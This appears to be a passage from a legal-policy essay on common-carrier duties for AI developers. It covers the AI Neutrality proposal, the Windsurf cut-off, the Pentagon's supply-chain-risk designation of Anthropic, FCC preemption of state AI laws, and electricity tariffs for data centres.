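*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that stopped large social media platforms from censoring or banning their users. Both states defended the laws partly as common-carrier rules. One federal appeals court had struck down Florida's law and another had upheld Texas's. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither court had properly analysed the challenge to each law as a whole. The majority also said that a business engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's speech, and that the First Amendment protects it from having to include messages it would rather leave out. As Ray notes, the majority did not mention common carriage, and Justice Alito criticised the omission.

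If a state cannot make a platform display a post the platform objects to, it should be at least as hard for the state to make an AI developer's model write one, provided the model's output counts as the developer's speech. It may not, because Anthropic's staff, for example, shape Claude's answers through training but don't choose the individual sentences. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in her separate opinion in *Moody*. She asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice at all when they let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful, and the Court has not answered that question.

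Calling developers common carriers would not settle how the First Amendment applies to them either. Ray sees three ways a court could treat a common carrier's speech: the First Amendment might restrict the carrier as it restricts the government, the duty to serve might override it, or it might protect the carrier as fully as any other business. He argues that a legislature cannot choose among these just by defining a company as a common carrier, because it could then remove any company's rights in the same way.

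A narrow duty would avoid most of these problems. A law that barred Anthropic from charging one software company more than another for the same service would not affect Claude's answers, and it would be much like ordinary commercial regulation. A law that barred Claude from refusing lawful requests would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge.

### The "AI Neutrality" proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan propose the narrower kind of duty. Their plan, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in January 2026, is named after net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not favour some internet traffic over other traffic. Its central clause copies a section of the Communications Act of 1934.

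Ramzanali and Rajan are concerned that a developer has a conflict of interest when it competes with its own customers or invests in some of them. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, a legal AI company that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to give Harvey better service than it gives competing legal start-ups, and they see no current law that would stop it. They also cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation, which found that a large cloud company had put an AI developer it partnered with ahead of a start-up that also needed chips.

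Telephone history gives the proposal some support. Lawrence describes how the Bell System controlled more than 85 per cent of local telephone service and stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. Courts and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to weaken that rule in the 1960s. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem followed. But a software company today can choose among several models, whereas Bell's customers had no other telephone company.

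Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a developer may be a "serial monopoly", dominant for the months after each major release. This is plausible for a start-up whose product works well only with the current best model, but less convincing for one that can send most of its work to other developers.

Their draft statute would bind anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and anyone who owns or controls such a provider. It has no minimum size, and it defines a foundation model as AI software that uses computational or statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs. That definition is so broad that an email company's spam filter might qualify. Congress could easily fix both problems with a revenue threshold and a narrower definition.

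The main duty is to avoid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability and the versions of a model on offer. Providers could still sell faster service at a higher price. The draft also prohibits some specific practices:

- bundling a model with a product that customers do not need in order to use it;
- favouring affiliated companies when computing power is scarce;
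- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- using private business information from a customer's app to compete with that app;
- making access depend on any of these practices.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their policies on quality, including who gets priority.

There are exceptions for companies controlled by a foreign adversary, for those on sanctions, export-control or national-security lists, and for compliance with other laws. The exception for fraud, illegal activity and security incidents contains a drafting mistake. Read literally, it means only that the law does not *require* a provider to protect against these things, but Ramzanali and Rajan plainly mean that the law should not *prevent* a provider from doing so.

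The draft does not specify who would enforce the duty or what would happen after a breach. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest enforcement by the FTC, the FCC or a new agency, perhaps with lawsuits by states and private companies. They think the FTC might be able to make a similar rule under its existing power over unfair competition, but that the rule would certainly face a legal challenge, so they prefer an act of Congress.

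### Windsurf and Claude

Windsurf made a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. By April 2025 the company had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and its agent's default model was a version of Claude. OpenAI was in talks to buy the company for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to its Claude 3 Sonnet models.

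Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf.

Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule, but their draft is less clear. It would cover Anthropic, and cutting off a customer is discrimination in access. Anthropic would argue, however, that a company about to join its main competitor is not "similarly situated" to an independent one, and that OpenAI might learn from Claude's outputs how to improve its own models. Windsurf would reply that a common carrier has to serve its competitors too, and that Windsurf did not yet belong to OpenAI. Windsurf probably has the better argument, at least until a sale goes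 through, but lawyers could still dispute much about what counts as "unreasonable".

The capacity argument would also be hard to judge. The draft bars a provider from favouring customers it owns or operates when computing capacity is scarce. Claude Code is an Anthropic product, not a separate customer, so Anthropic could argue that the ban does not apply to it. Ramzanali and Rajan intend their rule to cover a provider's own uses, but Congress would need to say so explicitly in the statute.

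How quickly an agency acts may matter more than how the duty is worded. Some frustrated Windsurf users left for competitors soon after the cut-off, so an agency would have needed to act within days to help. OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. By January 2026 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default model was again based on Claude. This suggests that a company can survive losing one supplier, although a smaller one might not have.

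### Refusals on safety grounds

A duty to treat customers equally would still allow most safety refusals. If Claude declines to help anyone build a biological weapon, it is not discriminating between customers. Even a stricter duty to serve all comers has traditionally allowed carriers to refuse dangerous goods.

An equal-treatment rule is harder to apply to legitimate requests that look dangerous. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The rule would allow this, because a public-health agency is not in the same position as an anonymous user. But a university laboratory or a small biotechnology company could then demand the same access, and a regulator would have to decide which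 of them were similar enough to the CDC to qualify.

Developers also release some models to selected customers first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which deployed its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. A strict duty to serve would have let any business demand access to Mythos the same day. The AI Neutrality draft's exception for security incidents might cover a staged release if Congress corrected the wording, but Anthropic would be invoking it for a risk that had not yet led to an incident.

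An order to serve would require different changes depending on how the developer restricts its model. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how it behaves, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. A court could quickly strike a clause from a usage policy, but Anthropic might have to retrain the model to remove a refusal that comes from training.

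Under any version of the duty, a regulator or judge would have the final say on whether a refusal was reasonable. At present the developer decides, and a dissatisfied customer, as the Pentagon was in 2026, can go elsewhere.

### "All lawful uses"

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it believed Claude was not reliable enough for these uses and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

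The demand resembled a common carrier's duty, but no common-carrier statute required it, and the department made it as a customer negotiating a contract. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made it general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

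Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal notices followed in early March and relied on two procurement statutes.

Many people accept the Pentagon's basic concern. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and even the judge who later ruled against the government agreed that the department could choose its supplier. But the concern does not by itself make Anthropic a security threat.

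### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. The act dates from the Korean War, and its main powers expire unless Congress renews them. It lets the President require any company that can do the work to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform them ahead of its other business. This is almost the opposite of a common-carrier law, because it puts one customer ahead of all the others. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

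The President could probably have used it to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude Gov and to give the Pentagon priority access to computing power during a shortage.

It is less certain that he could have removed the two restrictions. The Commerce Department's regulations forbid suppliers from imposing different terms on these priority orders, but let them reject a buyer who will not meet their "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms, since the Pentagon's version had included the two restrictions from the start. The government could reply that the phrase refers to price and payment, and that a policy written for one customer is not "regularly established".

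An order to retrain Claude would have had an even weaker legal basis. The same regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude trained to accept autonomous weapons work would be a new product. The government would have to argue that the act's broad wording overrides the regulations. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that question for themselves, and Anthropic would also invoke the First Amendment.

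The Pentagon may not have needed a new model, though. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means or monitor directly. If Claude Gov would already do the work, deleting two clauses would have been enough.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March 2026, because a different court reviews each statute. The courts reached opposite results.

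| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Did the definition cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
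| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts such as hidden code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found the security case very thin. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new model before use. Hegseth ordered the designation one business day before the date on the four-page memorandum justifying it. The memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March and emailed Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal.

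The D.C. Circuit majority held that "manipulate" in section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions under the narrower statute and saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and thought it covered only subversive or deceptive acts.

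Henderson's reading seems better. On the majority's view, almost any commercial software could qualify, and National Law Review gives the example of a supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. A government with that power could impose its terms on suppliers without a common-carrier law by threatening to exclude any that refused.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The D.C. Circuit thought the failed negotiation was the cause, since the department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety. The negotiation and Anthropic's public statements probably both played a part, and the memorandum makes the role of the statements hard to deny.

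Neither case is necessarily over. The government had appealed Lin's earlier temporary order to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) noted. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

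The designation under section 4713 stands for now, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it. Hegseth's wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic is no longer in force, and the government conceded in California that no statute had authorised it. The wider ban may still have some effect, because the remaining one covers products used "as part of the performance" of a contract, and contractors cannot easily tell whether that includes, say, an accounting tool that runs on Claude. National Law Review predicts that some will stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

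## The Communications Act and the FCC's claim over state AI laws

The Ohio courts applied state common law to Google, so they did not decide how federal communications law would classify an AI model. The main federal statute is the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress wrote for telephones and radio and substantially revised in 1996. It gives telephone companies the duties of common carriers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces it.

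Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to use the act to override state AI laws. It wants the FCC to do this under a section that preempts state rules keeping companies from offering telecommunications. The administration does not want to regulate OpenAI or Anthropic like telephone companies.

### Two definitions and a chatbot

Congress defined telecommunications as transmission "between or among points specified by the user, of information of the user's choosing". The information must arrive "without change in the form or content". A company provides a telecommunications service, such as telephone calling, if it offers that transmission "for a fee directly to the public".

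An information service gives customers a "capability for generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise using or supplying information "via telecommunications". Only telecommunications services have common-carrier duties.

A chatbot does not meet the Act's definition of telecommunications, because it writes a new text instead of passing the user's question on unchanged. The definition of an information service fits much better, since a chatbot generates, processes and retrieves information. The same goes for API access. *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), from Arizona, 21 other states and the District of Columbia, calls AI "a classic information service".

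The FCC has power over some uses of AI. In February 2024 it ruled that a 1991 law restricting "artificial" voices in robocalls covers voices made with AI. But that law regulates telephone calls, so the FCC could make this ruling without any power over the companies that make the models.

### Broadband, and whether AI falls outside both classes

The FCC classified broadband internet access as a telecommunications service in 2015, as an information service in 2018 and as a telecommunications service again in 2024. Courts upheld the first two decisions because they deferred to the agency under *Chevron*.

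In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the 2024 decision. *Loper Bright* had ended that deference, so the judges interpreted the act themselves. They held that broadband companies offer an information service because they give customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, such as a film on a streaming company's servers.

Harold Feld, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks this ruling may push AI out of both classes. His argument, in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, has three steps:

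1. An information service must reach its customers "via telecommunications".
2. The FCC treats telecommunications and information services as mutually exclusive, and broadband is now an information service.
3. A chatbot reaches its customers over broadband, so it does not reach them via telecommunications and is not an information service either.

The second step is doubtful. Broadband can be an information service only if it too reaches customers via some underlying telecommunications, and a chatbot's answers travel over the same lines. The argument would also exclude Netflix and Google Search, yet the Sixth Circuit wrote in the same opinion that "everyone agrees" such companies offer an information service. The more ordinary view, that a chatbot is an information service, is probably right. Feld's broader conclusion does not depend on this point, because the FCC has very little power over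 information services.

### Why an agency must be able to regulate before it can preempt

An agency can displace state law only on subjects that Congress gave it power over. If the FCC cannot regulate a service, its opinion that states should not regulate that service has no legal force.

In 2018, the FCC reclassified broadband, giving up most of its authority over it, and also tried to stop states from making their own rules. Ajit Pai, then the agency's chairman, wanted less regulation. In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but struck down the general ban on state rules. It held that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law". New York was later able to require cheap broadband plans for poor households.

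Republican officials reduced the FCC's authority over the internet to keep it free of regulation, and Feld finds it ironic that their successors now need that authority to block state regulation of AI.

Congress can still preempt state law directly, even on subjects that no agency regulates. Supporters of FCC action therefore have to find a provision of the Communications Act that already does so.

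### From the AI Action Plan to the FCC's inquiries

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the FCC evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act. Feld suspected that the White House chose the FCC because no other agency with the power to preempt state law dealt with even a vaguely relevant subject. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, soon said that section 253 of the act lets the agency step in when a state law blocks "modern infrastructure".

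On 30 September 2025 the FCC released two documents on removing barriers to building communications networks. Both were mainly about local permits and fees. In the first, an inquiry into wired networks, the FCC asked in a single sentence whether state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications services. The second, on wireless networks, had several paragraphs on AI. According to HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), the FCC asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for preempting state AI rules, which suggests that it may not have been confident of its authority to do so.

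President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also directed the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The order could not preempt state laws by itself, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorised.

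Six days later, 23 attorneys general, from 22 states and the District of Columbia, filed comments in the wired-network inquiry. Twenty-one were Democrats and two, from Tennessee and Utah, were Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reported. They complained that the FCC had not defined AI, which is hard to separate from other software. If the agency could preempt any state rule that touched AI, they argued, it could stop a court from disciplining a lawyer whose brief cited invented cases. Nobody had proposed this, but the example shows how hard it would be to limit such a power. In January 2026, *Reply Comments of the States* (2026), filed by California and 18 other states, made much the same case in the wireless proceeding.

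### What the FCC has done since

The wired-network inquiry led to proposed rules in June 2026. FCC's *Build America* (2026) sets out four of them:

- a presumption that a state or city breaks the law if it takes more than 120 days to decide on permits;
- a limit on fees, based on the government's actual costs;
- a requirement to count equipment or services demanded from a company towards that limit;
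- a ban on extra requirements for networks that also carry services other than telecommunications.

None of the proposed rules would preempt state AI laws. The FCC said it was considering whether to challenge specific state and local requirements on its own initiative, but it did not name them. The comment period closed in September and the reply period in November.

The FCC has moved faster where a state regulates telephone networks directly. *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reported in October that Carr had prepared an order to preempt California's rules on retiring old copper lines. AT&T had asked for the order in May.

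The disclosure proceeding that Trump ordered has apparently never begun. Carr promised to start it the day after Trump signed the order (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025). In January 2026 he said the FCC had been told to open it within 90 days (Broadband Breakfast, *CES2026*, 2026). But on 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarised a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws and mentioned no such proceeding. This evidence is indirect, but the FCC would have had to invite public comments, and a specialist news service would be unlikely to overlook that.

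A disclosure standard would also be harder to defend than an attack on a single state law, because the FCC would need power over AI developers themselves to order them to publish or report information.

### Section 253

Carr's preferred authority is section 253, which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. It bars any state or city rule that would "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company from providing a telecommunications service. Carr's phrase "modern infrastructure" does not appear in that prohibition.

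The five questions have unusual answers here, because section 253 restricts governments instead of companies:

1. Who is covered? State and local governments.
2. What act does the law regulate? Imposing a requirement that prevents someone from providing a telecommunications service.
3. Which authority has jurisdiction? The FCC, though many courts also hear these disputes.
4. What duty follows? Not to impose such a requirement, with exceptions.
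5. What happens on breach? The FCC preempts the requirement, as far as necessary, after giving notice and taking comments.

If the FCC's theory succeeded, section 253 would therefore free an AI developer from a state law without imposing any new federal obligation.

The best argument for using section 253 is that telecommunications companies use AI. INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and communications companies, wanted the FCC to look at state limits on AI in "network management, fraud prevention, or permitting automation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to AI that finds and repairs network faults. The CPAC Foundation, a conservative group, argued that compulsory AI studies, audits and disclosures could amount to indirect moratoria. The FCC ruled in 2018 that moratoria, meaning freezes or indefinite delays on permits, violate section 253, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling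 in 2020.

A state AI law might effectively prohibit a telecommunications service if, for example, it required a year-long audit before any company could use automated decision-making, and a telephone company needed such software to route its calls. This could happen even if the legislature had been thinking of job applications and loans. The definition of an information service would help the company because it excludes the use of information-processing capabilities to manage a telecommunications system, so AI that routes calls can count as part of the telephone service.

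This argument is narrow. INCOMPAS itself described the proposal as "targeted in that it does not regulate AI models writ large". The proposal could protect a telephone company's use of AI from a state law, but it would not exempt OpenAI from a state chatbot law. In the imaginary case, the FCC could preempt the audit rule only to the extent necessary, probably only for telecommunications networks.

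The attorneys general have two main answers. One is that AI is an information service, so the FCC cannot preempt state laws about it. This argument works well against a general claim of authority, but less well against section 253, which applies to a law because of its effect on telecommunications, not its subject. For example, a city's rules about digging up roads can violate section 253 even though they are not telecommunications regulations.

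The attorneys general also make a stronger argument, that nobody had tried to show that state AI laws restrict companies enough to be preempted. In a 1997 decision, the FCC required that a state rule "materially inhibit or limit" a company's ability to compete before it could be preempted, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a mere possibility of prohibition was not enough. The attorneys general list laws on deepfakes, scams, rent-setting software and telling consumers when they are dealing with AI. It is hard to see how any of these could keep a telephone company out of business.

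A bolder version of the supporters' argument would rest on how companies pay for networks. The FCC has long applied section 253 to networks that carry telecommunications and other services together. Its 2026 proposal cited ACA Connects, another trade association, which argued that whether a company builds a network at all often depends on broadband profits, so a state cap on broadband prices could prevent telephone service too. Supporters could likewise argue that demand for AI helps pay for new fibre, so a law that reduces AI use reduces construction. But a state tax on streaming films could have a similar effect, and Congress surely did not mean to preempt every law that makes the internet less profitable.

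A state law that did have a prohibitive effect might still survive, because section 253(b) protects requirements that treat competitors neutrally and are necessary for certain purposes, such as public safety and consumers' rights. Many AI laws have these aims, but the attorneys general object that states would have to justify each law to the FCC.

The FCC also says it can declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with section 253, as it did with permit freezes in 2018. Commissioner Anna Gomez doubts this. Section 253(d) requires the FCC to preempt "such statute, regulation, or legal requirement" once it finds a violation, which suggests to her that the agency must proceed case by case (Gomez, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*). She was discussing permits and fees, but if she is right, the FCC could not preempt state AI laws as a class either. It would have to show how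 each particular law affects telecommunications.

The FCC may be getting more cautious. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a plan to let its staff decide preemption petitions that raise new questions.

### Ancillary authority and the general provisions

Courts sometimes let the FCC regulate a service without express authority from Congress, under a doctrine called ancillary authority. The subject must fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction over communication by wire and radio, and the rule must be reasonably necessary for a duty Congress did give it. Feld notes that the FCC used ancillary authority to preempt state regulation of internet telephone calls. These calls were closely related to the FCC's main work because they compete with ordinary telephone calls and often connect to them.

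The link to a chatbot is much weaker. Feld relies on *American Library Association v. FCC*, in which the FCC had ordered manufacturers to build copy protection into devices that receive digital television. The D.C. Circuit held that the FCC's jurisdiction covered the transmission of a programme but not what a device did with it afterwards. A model processes a question after it has arrived and before the answer is sent, so the same reasoning would put it outside the FCC's jurisdiction.

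Feld also cites *MPAA v. FCC*, in which the same court struck down a rule requiring broadcasters to provide spoken descriptions of what was on screen. The FCC's general power over broadcasting did not let it require specific content. An AI disclosure standard would have a similar problem. The FCC would also have to name the duty that the standard helped it perform, and a wish for uniform national rules would not be enough.

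The general provisions offer little more:

- Section 201(b) forbids unjust and unreasonable practices, but only in connection with telecommunications services.
- Section 303 gives the FCC broad power over radio. It is difficult to see what a state chatbot law has to do with the use of radio frequencies.
- Section 332(c)(7), which the FCC cited in its wireless proposal, limits state control over the placement, construction and modification of wireless facilities. A law on chatbots does not regulate where anyone puts an antenna.
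- Section 1302, formerly known as section 706, tells the FCC to act if advanced networks are not reaching all Americans quickly enough. In 2018 the FCC decided that this was a statement of policy and gave it no new powers. Even if it changed its mind again, the section is about building networks.

In its 2026 proposal, the FCC relied on sections 201(b) and 303 alongside section 253 to support rules on permits and fees. Sections 201(b) and 303 may let the agency fill in the details of section 253, but they do not make an AI model a telecommunications service.

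Carr's practical argument for national rules is stronger than his legal one. He said state legislators had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and that a start-up cannot hire 50 lawyers to launch a product. That is a reasonable argument to make to Congress, which could preempt state laws without fitting AI into a telephone statute.

### The Federal Trade Commission's route

The FTC has tried to reach the same goal through consumer protection law. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement based on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. According to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias, warns ‘ideological objectives’ could violate federal*, the theory is that customers expect AI systems to aim at accurate answers, so a developer that distorts answers for undisclosed ideological reasons may be deceiving them. The FTC argues that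 federal law would preempt a state law requiring such distortion because it would conflict with section 5. The FTC has a better starting point than the FCC, because section 5 already applies to AI companies. But Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argues that section 5 is too general to displace state consumer laws, which have long operated beside it, and that the FTC would have to make a formal rule. A developer could also often obey both laws by telling customers how a state requires it to adjust its answers. The FTC's main example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state legislature had already repealed, according to Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

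## Electricity law when AI developers buy and produce power

Utility law already affects AI developers through their electricity. A data centre usually buys power at prices and on conditions that a public commission has approved, so the law applies without extending an old definition to cover AI models. Some technology companies also sell power, and one of Google's subsidiaries is a public utility under federal law.

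### Two definitions of a public utility

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides regulation of the electricity business between the states and what is now the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). According to FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), the agency regulates interstate transmission, interstate wholesale sales (sales to buyers who will resell the power), and the facilities for both. The states regulate retail sales to the final user, and they generally control local distribution and decide which power plants are built and where.

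The act defines a public utility as any person who owns or operates facilities under FERC's jurisdiction, with exceptions for government-owned systems and many cooperatives. A company can meet this definition without owning a power line, because FERC treats a wholesale seller's contracts and records as "facilities". Google Energy, which FERC authorised in 2010 to sell power at market prices, is a public utility for that reason. Public utilities must charge "just and reasonable" rates and must not discriminate unduly between customers. FERC can order refunds and impose penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

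State definitions of a public utility usually depend on whom a company serves. Pennsylvania's definition covers anyone who owns or operates equipment for producing, transmitting, distributing or furnishing electricity "to or for the public for compensation", but not anyone who supplies only themselves. A data centre that only uses electricity is a customer under both definitions.

The federal and state governments can both regulate the same electricity on its way to a data centre. If a power plant sells to a retail supplier, and the supplier sells to the data centre, FERC regulates the first sale and the state regulates the second. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) confirmed this division in June. The state also decides how to divide wholesale and transmission costs among households, factories and data centres, but it cannot reject a wholesale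 rate that FERC has approved.

The division works differently for each of the main ways to power a data centre:

| Arrangement | Example | Who is a utility? | Who sets the terms? | What is in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply through the local utility | AEP Ohio's data-centre customers | AEP Ohio | Ohio's commission for retail service, FERC for transmission and wholesale power | Who pays for new lines if the expected demand never appears |
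| A site beside a power plant | Amazon's data centres at Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant | The plant's owner under federal law, and the local utility, PPL, under both | FERC for the plant's connection and for transmission, Pennsylvania for the retail sale | How much the data centre relies on the grid, and what it should pay |
| The developer's own plant, or an affiliate's | xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi | Possibly nobody | Mainly the owner, within environmental law | Air permits, and whether supplying one affiliate counts as serving the public |

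### Ohio's minimum payment

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, delivers electricity to a large cluster of data centres. If a customer requests 200 megawatts for a data centre, the utility may have to build lines and substations years before it knows whether the customer will use that much. Utilities normally recover the cost of this construction from all their customers, under the revenue formula for utility prices.

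In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a special tariff, a published set of prices and conditions, for new data centres. Ratepayer advocates considered the tariff a victory, according to *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs* (Zuckerman, 2025). A data centre must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity it says it will need, even if it uses less (WVXU, *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state*, 2026). The requirement lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the data centre builds up its use.

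In a hypothetical example, a data centre contracts for 200 megawatts, and the lines and substations for it cost AEP Ohio $24 million a year. The utility recovers this through a monthly charge of $10,000 per megawatt. The data centre then uses only 100 megawatts.

| | No minimum | 85 per cent minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts billed | 100 | 170 |
| Data centre pays per year | $12.0m | $20.4m |
| Cost left for other customers | $12.0m | $3.6m |

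If AEP Ohio spread the remaining cost evenly over 1.5 million other customers, each would pay $8 a year without the minimum and $2.40 with it. Power lines last for decades, so other customers could also have to pay some of the cost if the data centre closed when its contract ended.

The tariff affects AI developers indirectly. The covered entity is AEP Ohio, which the state commission regulates as a supplier of electricity to consumers. The utility must by law charge the approved rates, while the data centre has the obligations of a customer, including an exit fee if it ends its contract early.

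Demand fell sharply once developers had to commit money. WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that AEP Ohio had projected 30,000 megawatts of new data-centre demand, but developers signed agreements for only 5,642. Including earlier contracts, the company still expects about 18,000 megawatts of projects by 2035.

AEP Ohio says this fall shows that the tariff works. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, says the 30,000-megawatt figure was always speculative. Both could be right, since a developer can ask several utilities for power before it chooses a site, and requiring a financial commitment discourages that. But AEP Ohio would probably never have built lines for all of the 24,000 megawatts that dropped out, so the fall does not show that the tariff saved customers the cost of serving them.

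The commission has since added other protections. In April 2026 it approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centres, according to WVXU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In August it acted to protect customers on default service. Ohio customers can choose their electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio must supply those who do not. A large data centre that suddenly returned to this default service could raise the price for everyone on it. The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026) reported that data centres must now give 180 days' notice before returning, and that AEP Ohio will buy their power separately and charge them the full cost.

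Two Ohio legislators, a Republican and a Democrat, have proposed similar contracts for the whole state. Their bill would also bar utilities from charging other customers for costs that data centres cause.

No retail tariff can fully protect households from the effect of data centres on wholesale prices. Ohio belongs to a regional market run by PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C. If data centres in Virginia use up the region's spare generating capacity, customers in Ohio pay more too.

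### Data centres beside power plants

A developer can avoid some of the wait for new lines by building next to an existing power plant. FERC calls such a customer a "co-located load" if it connects on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid.

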